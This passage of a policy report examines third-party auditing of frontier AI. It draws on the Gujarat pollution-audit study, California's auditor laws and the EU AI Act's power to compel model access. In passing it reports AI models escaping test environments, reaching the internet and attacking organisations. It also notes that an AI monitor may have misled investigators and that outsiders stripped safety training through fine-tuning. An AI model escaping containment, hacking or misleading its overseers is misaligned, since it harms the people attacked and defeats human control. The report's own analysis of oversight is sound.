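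The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme. But some false reporting continued. At plants under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

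Some plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The decrease was mostly in water pollution. Air pollution and the share of readings within the legal limits did not change significantly.

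The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the regulator was most likely to act against them if auditors reported honestly. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee without reporting accurately if there were no re-checks, and would still profit from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not assigned.

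### What carries over from pollution to AI

The Gujarat results are strong evidence that audits can fail because of who chooses and pays the auditor, even when the auditors are qualified and risk losing their certification. The same audit firms reported differently under different rules, so hiring people of good character is probably not enough. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe every market for outside audits has the same underlying problem. An AI developer creates this problem when it picks its own auditor.

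The re-checks would be much harder to copy for AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest AI auditors might disagree about whether a model can meaningfully help someone build a weapon, and a bonus for accuracy makes sense only if somebody knows the right answer. Re-checks could still work for narrower questions, such as whether a test score can be reproduced or whether a manager approved a release beforehand.

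Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the study's market in the first year. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. A lottery among so few people could send an expert on biological weapons to check a company's cybersecurity. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in complex settings.

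AI developers can withhold access to their next model as well as money. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators, who need that access, may avoid findings that would endanger it. Even a nonprofit funded by donations faces this pressure. A central fund would remove it only if developers also lost the power to turn auditors away, and even a legal duty to admit auditors may not achieve that. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, although the penalty could be closure. Some had closed or had a claim to exemption, but others took the risk.

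Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator acted on high readings. An AI audit with bad findings would have a similar effect only if it led to a penalty or cost the developer customers. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so an auditor who found such a breach could help California's attorney general. The law has no comparable penalty for a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous.

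### What financial auditing learned

Financial auditing has a much longer record. Before the US energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen could therefore audit work it had helped design, and it risked losing both sources of income if it upset Enron.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, and investigates and fines auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, spoke in favour of making companies change auditors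 periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still pay their own auditors.

The board's inspectors have repeatedly complained that auditors are careless and tick boxes, completing the required steps in a way that may miss a deeper problem. Brundage and colleagues add that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, although the public often believes that a clean audit rules it out. These complaints do not show whether audits improved after 2002, since inspectors who look for faults will find more of them. But inspection did not end auditors' dependence on their clients. If AI companies and governments copied only the oversight board, they would keep the payment arrangement that preceded the false reports in Gujarat.

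### Remedies for the conflict of interest

The simplest remedy is to forbid any fee that depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, already includes this rule in its first standard. The rule stops a developer from paying for a pass, but an auditor can still expect to get more work if it passes the developer.

An auditor with many clients can better afford to lose one. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An AI auditor with no other business would need at least ten equal clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI might have to be higher, or that auditors might need other kinds of work.

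Rotation forces a company to change auditors after some years, while assignment takes away its choice of auditor. The Gujarat evidence favours assignment, because the old system already had a three-year limit and still produced false reports. An auditor about to leave one plant could be lenient in the hope of being hired by the next. Frequent rotation also wastes what the auditor has learned, which would be a serious loss at a company as complicated as an AI developer.

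Under pooled funding, the developer does not pay its auditor directly. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or business customers. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers and regulators especially promising. Insurers want accurate audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they have less reason to care about harms they do not cover, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse a single scheme, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They call for progress by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

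Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between a developer and its auditor. Without them, auditors might go easy on a company they hoped would soon hire them. But the field is small, so a long ban could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer's recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor. Many AI experts also own shares in AI companies. The lead auditor should own none in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

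Inspection of auditors comes closest to the re-checks in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to accredit auditors, examine their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would be expensive, but even occasional repeats would discourage auditors from publishing conclusions that another team could not support. The body's board would need many members from outside both AI and auditing to prevent capture by the industry.

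### Who is asking for audits

Many of the people calling for audits stand to gain from them. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, as well as the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. They recommend that governments require audits when buying AI, especially for health care and defence, and that AI companies selling to governments carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Both measures would create business for organisations like theirs. Some are nonprofits, but these also want funding and access to models.

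This interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, particularly their claims about how soon the higher levels will be feasible. They also ask for rules that would constrain auditors, including inspection, disclosure of conflicts of interest and loss of accreditation for bad work. That counts in their favour, although strict accreditation can protect established auditors from new competitors.

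Anthropic has also called for compulsory evaluation. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on auditors, quotes a proposal the company published in June 2026. Each covered developer would have to engage a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims. These terms are generous to an auditor, but the developer would apparently still choose whom to engage.

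### California's two laws on auditors

California adopted some of these remedies on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The organisation Fathom sponsored SB 813 and also has a representative among Brundage's co-authors.

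The signed text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set out, by January 1, 2028, how an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO) and the criteria for judging applicants. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, ability to assess risk and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Under these criteria, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law therefore adopts the simplest remedy but still lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

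SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO or submit to an audit before they build, release or run AI in California, according to the last section of the text that GovBuddy reproduces. Developers have only a modest reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified through the law, but this does not decide the case.

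The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Technology trade associations opposed that version. The signed law does not create a commission or specify how safe a model has to be. It requires the agency to consider existing standards when deciding who qualifies as an IVO.

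AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) records the bill as it stood in March 2026, when legislators could still amend it. That version required auditors to enrol with the same agency and describe their procedures, which the agency would publish. Auditors could have no financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee. They could not join a company within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Anyone could report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website.

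These duties applied only to audits that another California statute required. On July 1, 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state had not yet enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, and SB 813 did not add one. Illinois requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

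## The view that public authorities should be able to compel access

Supporters of compulsory access want a public body to be able to examine a closed model even if its developer refuses. A developer can often choose its private auditor, limit what the auditor sees or decline an audit altogether, and a government without legal powers is in much the same position as that auditor. EU officials had no power at the time to compel access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities had raised concern. They asked for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web.

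A government with the power to compel access can fine a company that refuses or keep its product off the market, while a private auditor can only report the refusal or resign.

Governments also hold knowledge that private testers lack. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, the grader has to know how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is classified. Without it, a developer's staff may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible wrong one. This is a good argument for testing by US or UK agencies, but a weaker one for testing by the European Commission, the EU's executive, because military secrets in Europe belong mainly to national governments.

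Finally, an authority with its own powers can open an inquiry without an invitation. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that officials had learned of the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog". A right of access would have let officials check the company's account afterwards, but it would not by itself have changed how they learned of the break-in, because they have to suspect something before they know where to look.

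### When the EU may evaluate a model

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the most developed power to compel access. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and sets extra duties for those with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the Act also covers harms short of catastrophe.

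The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission did not gain the power to enforce them, including by demanding access, until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents and information it has already requested are not enough. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk across the EU. For a risk investigation, the article does not require the Office to request documents first or to suspect a violation. In either case the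 Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The official text marks changes made by the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, and shows none in this article.

Article 92 provides for risk investigations, particularly those that follow a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, with reasons and relevant facts. The Office may also act without an alert. Before demanding access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue is optional, so a developer cannot postpone access by asking for one.

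### What the Commission may demand

Article 92 lets the European Commission request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Developers could have disputed for years whether that included the weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, settles that question and many others.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and set a deadline. Article 92 also requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusal. The developer therefore knows what it has to provide, and can object if the demand goes beyond the stated purpose.

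The access may include:

- an API
- internal access
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is interacting with it.

The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission may request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The access it requests must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. Measuring how often the public product gives dangerous answers might justify only API access, while searching for hidden behaviour could justify access to the weights.

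The decision may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can process in a given time). Without these standards, a developer could technically comply while providing a connection too slow or rate-limited for the millions of requests needed to check a claim about very rare answers. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". METR and Redwood Research worked under such a constraint at OpenAI, where they could not query the main model involved in the break-in.

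The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that could read the test prompts might train its next model to pass them, or add a filter that blocked them. The prompts might also reveal classified information. But without these logs, the developer may not notice an intruder using an evaluator's account. The Commission would need to keep its own secure record to detect intruders and to let someone repeat the test.

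These provisions concern the model and the machines it runs on. They do not mention staff interviews, which the private audits in the previous section would include. The Commission can separately request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, and would probably use that power to learn how a company made a decision.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list and appoint people from it without a further procedure, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use EU procurement rules. The developer does not choose the experts, just as the plants in Gujarat did not choose their auditors under the reformed system.

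When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This includes contracts with competitors of the developer under evaluation, since an expert could favour a client by being harsh on its rival. Experts must declare their interests, keep information confidential and maintain proper information security throughout the appointment.

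A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify anyone. The European Commission has to weigh it, but would have trouble working under an outright ban, because the people who know closed models best have often tested them for developers. The Commission's list of panel members shows how small the field is. Most are academics, but the panel also includes Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of the evaluation company Apollo Research.

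Developers may object to an expert in writing but cannot veto one. An objection leads to the expert's dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose changed circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

The regulation does not specify who pays for the computing time, which can be expensive. The investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators also used an OpenAI model to read the messages of about 1,200 agents, and could not rule out that it had misled them. An authority that relied on free credits from the company it was investigating would lose some of the independence that the appointment rules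 protect.

### Penalties for refusing

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, give incorrect or misleading information, ignore a measure the Commission has requested, or fail to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, far above California's maximum for a violation.

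Refusing access is an offence in itself, so the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous. If it did, a developer with a dangerous model would do best to withhold the evidence. But a fine does not provide access to the model, and a rich company might pay it rather than let officials in.

The Commission may go further and keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before a full examination. In ordinary proceedings, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

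### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Commission cannot evaluate every model itself, so much of the outside testing in Europe depends on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that describes one way of complying with the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that most leading Western developers signed the code, though Meta did not.

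The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories that make models with systemic risk to having "independent external" evaluators test those models, in addition to the signatories' own tests. It defines these evaluators as people or bodies that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, skill in model evaluation and suitable security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need.

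The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, output probabilities and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about the training data, the results of past tests, and enough computing power to repeat long runs. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. As written, these terms would give outside testers far better access than they have usually had.

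There are two exceptions, and both depend heavily on the developer's judgement. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must have no known differences likely to make it more dangerous, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A cheaper version of an existing product might qualify, but a new flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessors should not.

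The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. With so few specialists, some good-faith searches will fail. Others may fail because the developer offered poor terms, and the exception does not specify a minimum fee.

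The exceptions can also combine to leave a series of models without outside testing. A developer might find no evaluator for a new model, complete the rest of its risk assessment, judge the risk acceptable and send its report to the AI Office. That model can then become the reference for later ones, which may be exempt because they resemble it. The AI Office could still intervene under Article 92, so the exceptions are less worrying if it has the staff to check how developers use them.

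An early draft would have involved public authorities more directly. According to The Decoder, it called on signatories to have their models independently tested before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". In the final version, the developer appoints the evaluators.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

An early test of the Commission's powers involved OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's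 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the two companies' breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

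On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So in these cases the Commission has asked questions but has not yet demanded access to a model. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the main condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92. Access to the models would help it find out whether they still try to escape from a test, but it would need the companies' logs to establish what happened in the summer.

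### Whether the Act reaches research models

Lawyers doubt that the Commission can penalise the companies for the break-ins, because both happened during testing and the Act has exemptions for research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

A developer could make a serious argument that the EU AI Act gives the Commission no power over unreleased models. Article 92 allows evaluations only of general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(6) also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release.

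Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, concludes that the Act most plausibly covers models that a company uses only internally, unless the company developed and deployed them solely for scientific research. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". Its definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between internal and external users. On this reading, a company that also used its unreleased research model to help its legal department could not claim the research exemption.

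Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which would gain work from wider coverage, but calls the matter an open question. The "own use" argument has two weaknesses as applied to Article 92. First, it depends on use in the EU, and a US company might run its internal models entirely in the United States. Second, "own use" applies to AI systems, while the Act covers providers of general-purpose models when they place them on the market. Pistillo must therefore also read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include some internal use.

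The Commission has a stronger case when the developer sells the model. Pistillo notes that the Act and the code require developers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If a model escapes from a test and later goes on sale in Europe, the escape may be evidence that the developer assessed its risks badly. The definition excludes research models only "before" they reach the market. The Next Web describes one of the OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI could not rely on that exclusion for it.

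Public authorities would still find it hard to get access to a model that a company never sells, even if it were more capable than anything on the market. SB 53 covers internal use but does not include a right of inspection.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with developers, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. Developers can negotiate what these bodies see and for how long, and a developer that declined testing would not face a fine like those the EU can impose.

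| | EU evaluation under Article 92 | External evaluation under the EU code | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | The Commission | The developer | The institute, once the developer agrees to a test |
| Depth of access | Up to whatever employees have | Whatever is adequate for the test, including internals where appropriate | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| If the developer refuses | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | It may have to show another way of complying with the Act | No penalty for refusing |

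Voluntary testing has some advantages. A developer may show an institute an unfinished model because the institute cannot punish the developer for what it finds, and the two can agree on a test in days without a formal decision. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter praise the British institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through headhunting, quick decisions and pay that was unusually high for government. They point out that it did so without any regulation to enforce.

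But cooperation is least reliable when it matters most, because a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to withhold a model, offer a weaker version or allow too little time. Like the private evaluators in the previous section, an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may soften its criticism to protect its access to the next model. A legal power to compel access can help even if the authority rarely uses it, because it gives developers more reason to agree to reasonable requests.

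US federal policy has so far relied on developers' agreement, as in the June 2026 executive order on early access to cyber-capable models. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. An inspector would have to examine the developer's systems to check whether the switch worked. ARI's proposal for federal examinations is closer to the European approach.

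### Whether governments can do the work

The AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in June, saying that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people and the whole Office more than 140. The code's drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

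Around 40 people have to test models, read developers' reports, watch for incidents and supervise outside experts. They are too few to examine every model and risk, so they have to decide which risks come first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews that the Commission should not spend all its effort on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, hoped the Office would not waste its energy on "niche concerns".

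Outside experts can add skill, but someone at the Commission has to decide what to ask and judge the answers. The staff shortage is a reason to reserve compulsory evaluations for serious cases and let private auditors do more of the routine work. It does not justify going without the power to compel access, because even a large staff could not examine a model that its developer refused to show.

### Pressure on the authority

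Companies can capture a regulator, so that it serves the industry it oversees. Its staff may hope for jobs at the companies or rely on them to explain the technology. The EU's rules on experts reduce some of these conflicts, and its scientific panel gives people outside the Commission a formal way to raise an alarm. These measures offer less protection against political pressure. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears that the US government will treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests.

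A government might drop a harsh finding to protect its car exports, just as a private auditor might drop one to keep a client. A regulator under such pressure might have broad powers but rarely use them, and outsiders could find it hard to tell that regulator from one that had found nothing wrong.

### Secrecy and misuse

The public may learn little from a government evaluation. The EU regulation protects business secrets and other confidential information, and it does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results. Some details should stay private, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. But if the Commission released only a statement that a model had passed, people would have to trust the government about its safety instead of the developer. The Commission could publish the questions it asked, the kind of access it had and its main conclusions without giving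 attackers much help.

Governments also have their own uses for the models they test. A model that finds software flaws could help a security service break into foreign computers, and an official with access to the weights might copy them. A less scrupulous government could use inspections to punish a company whose chatbot criticised it. The EU's rules offer some protection. Each request must state a purpose, and the access must fit that purpose. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

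The power to switch off logging weakens that protection, because the developer may not be able to tell whether evaluators kept to the stated purpose. Evaluators could instead work on a controlled machine, with a log that neither they nor the developer could alter and that a court could open in a dispute.

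## The view that independent researchers should be able to repeat the tests

Supporters of the fourth view want outside researchers to be able to repeat a company's published tests of its closed model, and to run tests of their own, without asking the company's permission. Under the first three views, the public has to trust an account of the model from the company, an auditor or the government. Supporters of the fourth view would rather rely on results from several unconnected teams.

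### Why repetition counts as evidence

Scientists trust a measurement more after another laboratory has repeated it, because the second laboratory is unlikely to share the first one's mistakes or its hopes for the result. A developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities hopes for a low score, and an auditor may hope to please the developer. A university researcher with no ties to either has less reason to distort the result, although academics have their own interest in alarming findings, which attract more attention than dull ones.

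In early 2024, independent researchers largely could not repeat companies' tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that no leading company had published evaluations of its safeguards that others could reproduce.

If a biological weapons test is flawed, ten honest teams could repeat it and all report the same reassuring score. Researchers therefore also need to devise their own tests, because different tests can reveal different flaws. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found in models already on the market. Some safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and some failed against ordinary persuasion techniques. Other researchers used developers' own fine-tuning services to remove a model's safety training without being detected.

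If ten teams each have a one in five chance of finding a particular flaw and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten use the same method, the chance may be barely better than one in five. Ten teams with different languages and methods are therefore far more useful than ten similar ones, which is a good reason not to limit access to a few groups near the developers' offices. The record of outside discoveries is strong evidence that open testing finds real flaws, but weaker evidence against appointed auditors, because nobody knows how many of the same flaws an auditor with deep access would have found.

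### What scientific norms would require of a developer

Researchers in many fields register their test plan before they see any results. An AI developer could do the same by filing a dated plan with an outside registry. The plan would state the model version, the questions, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. SB 53 lets developers change their danger thresholds, and a registered plan would let readers tell whether a developer changed a threshold before or after learning the score.

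A second norm is to publish the prompts, the settings, the tools the model could use and the code that scored its answers. The scoring code is especially important because testers often have another AI model grade the answers, and graders differ in strictness.

Developers would also have to report every run, including those that went badly. For example, a model with a 10% chance of completing each of 50 hacking tasks would complete five on average. In any single run, it would have about a 3% chance of completing no more than one, for a score of 2% or lower. If the developer ran the test 20 times and published only the lowest score, it would have about an even chance of reporting 2% or less, which would be accurate for that run but would badly mislead readers about the model's true rate.

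A second team would repeat the work. It could start by running the developer's own code, which would catch arithmetic errors and false reporting. It could then rebuild the test from the written description, which might reveal that the result depended on a detail nobody had thought to mention. Both steps require a snapshot of the model.

Machine learning conferences have already tried to enforce some of these habits. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Authors had to state, among other things, how many times they ran each experiment, which settings they tried and whether readers could get the code. In 2021 the conference replaced it with a broader checklist that also covers a paper's limitations and possible harms to society. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist, extends the approach to scientists in other fields who use machine learning, and includes questions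 about whether test data leaked into the training data.

The NeurIPS guidance now covers closed models. Access to a model may be limited to registered users, but other researchers should have some path to verifying the results. That is close to what supporters of the fourth view want. But the guidance binds only people who want to publish at the conference, and a developer can release a safety report on its own website without this review. Conference reviewers also seldom rerun the experiments, so a completed checklist is still largely a self-report.

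### How economists certify results on secret data

A developer might object that nobody can repeat a test on a secret model. Economists have faced a similar problem with tax, income and health records. As Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues explain in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019), governments often release these records only to accredited users inside a secure computing environment. Another economist who doubts a published result cannot simply download the records and check.

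In France, researchers can ask cascad, a nonprofit certification agency, to check for them. It works with CASD, the centre that hosts confidential government data. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A researcher who has used data at CASD requests a reproducibility certificate and supplies the code behind the paper's results.
2. The authority responsible for the data, notably France's committee on statistical secrecy, authorises the check.
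3. A cascad reviewer enters a secure environment separate from the one the researcher used.
4. The reviewer runs the code on the original data and compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper.
5. If they match, the researcher can send the certificate to a journal along with the manuscript.

The agency's founders describe the rerun and the certificate in Times Higher Education's *Data police force will help clean up research*. CASD reports that the partners have completed more than 30 certifications since their pilot. This shows that the method works, but not that it could handle hundreds of tests a year. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, certification is meant only to test whether the code and data reproduce the published results, so a paper with a poor method could still earn a certificate.

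Staff at the Bank of Portugal's research laboratory rerun outside researchers' code themselves. *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) explains that the researchers work remotely on data that staff have deliberately altered. The researchers can write and debug their programs, but the output from the altered data is worthless as evidence. Staff then run the finished scripts on the real data.

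A researcher could develop a test on an open-weight model and send the finished script to a certifier, which would run it on the closed model through hosted access. The certifier would publish the score, the model version and whether the score matched the developer's, and neither the researcher nor the public would see the weights. If a claim depends on fine-tuning or on a version without filters, this might be the only way a developer would let others repeat the test.

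In the French scheme, CASD controls the data, rather than the economist who makes the claim. An AI version would lack this advantage because the developer both makes the claim and holds the model, so it could give the certifier a safer version than the one customers use. Leaving the rerun to the developer's own staff, following the Portuguese approach, would be worse still, because the company would be confirming its own result.

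### Registered access in genomics

A certifier repeats one test at a time, so an AI scheme that let many researchers explore a model freely would need a way to admit them in large numbers. Genomics has developed one, called registered access. Geneticists became interested in it when data that had seemed harmless turned out to carry some risk. A large British consortium, for example, had shared summary statistics about its participants' DNA, but began to require registration after other scientists showed that such statistics could potentially be used to identify individuals.

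Dyke and colleagues' proposal for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health admits two groups, researchers and clinical professionals. Researchers rely on their employer or on a colleague who vouches for them, which helps students who have no publications or permanent post. Clinicians can instead give a licence number. Anyone who fits neither group can apply to a committee, which decides case by case. The designers considered relying on publication records but worried about journals that publish almost anything for a fee.

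Applicants then accept standard terms. They must keep the data secure and respect the limits that patients set when they consented. They must not try to identify anyone by combining the data with other sources, except with prior written permission, for instance to study privacy risks. That exception is a useful precedent for AI because it lets researchers attempt what the rules otherwise forbid to find out how easy it is.

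The sanctions rely heavily on employers. If a registered user breaks the terms, the data's custodians would probably ask the user's institution to discipline that person, as it would for plagiarism or fabricated results. The system can also withdraw a person's status, and must do so promptly when someone leaves the profession. Dyke and colleagues found that deciding which institutions to trust was often harder and more controversial than checking individuals. A person admitted on a colleague's word may have no institution behind them, and the colleague might be liable for what they do.

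### A version for AI models

An AI scheme could borrow most of this design, but an independent registrar should run it, because a developer in charge of its own scheme could turn away its critics. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of joining its access programmes, while others got no reply. They suggest that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to authorise.

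The registrar would admit researchers whose institutions confirmed them, and a committee would consider journalists, independent testers and others without an institution. Registrants would promise to use the model only for research, to store dangerous outputs securely, and to warn the developer before publishing a method that could cause serious harm. In return, they would get usage limits high enough for large tests, access to preserved model versions, and the right to publish without the developer's approval. They would not have to submit each project for review, so they could test a new model the day it is released.

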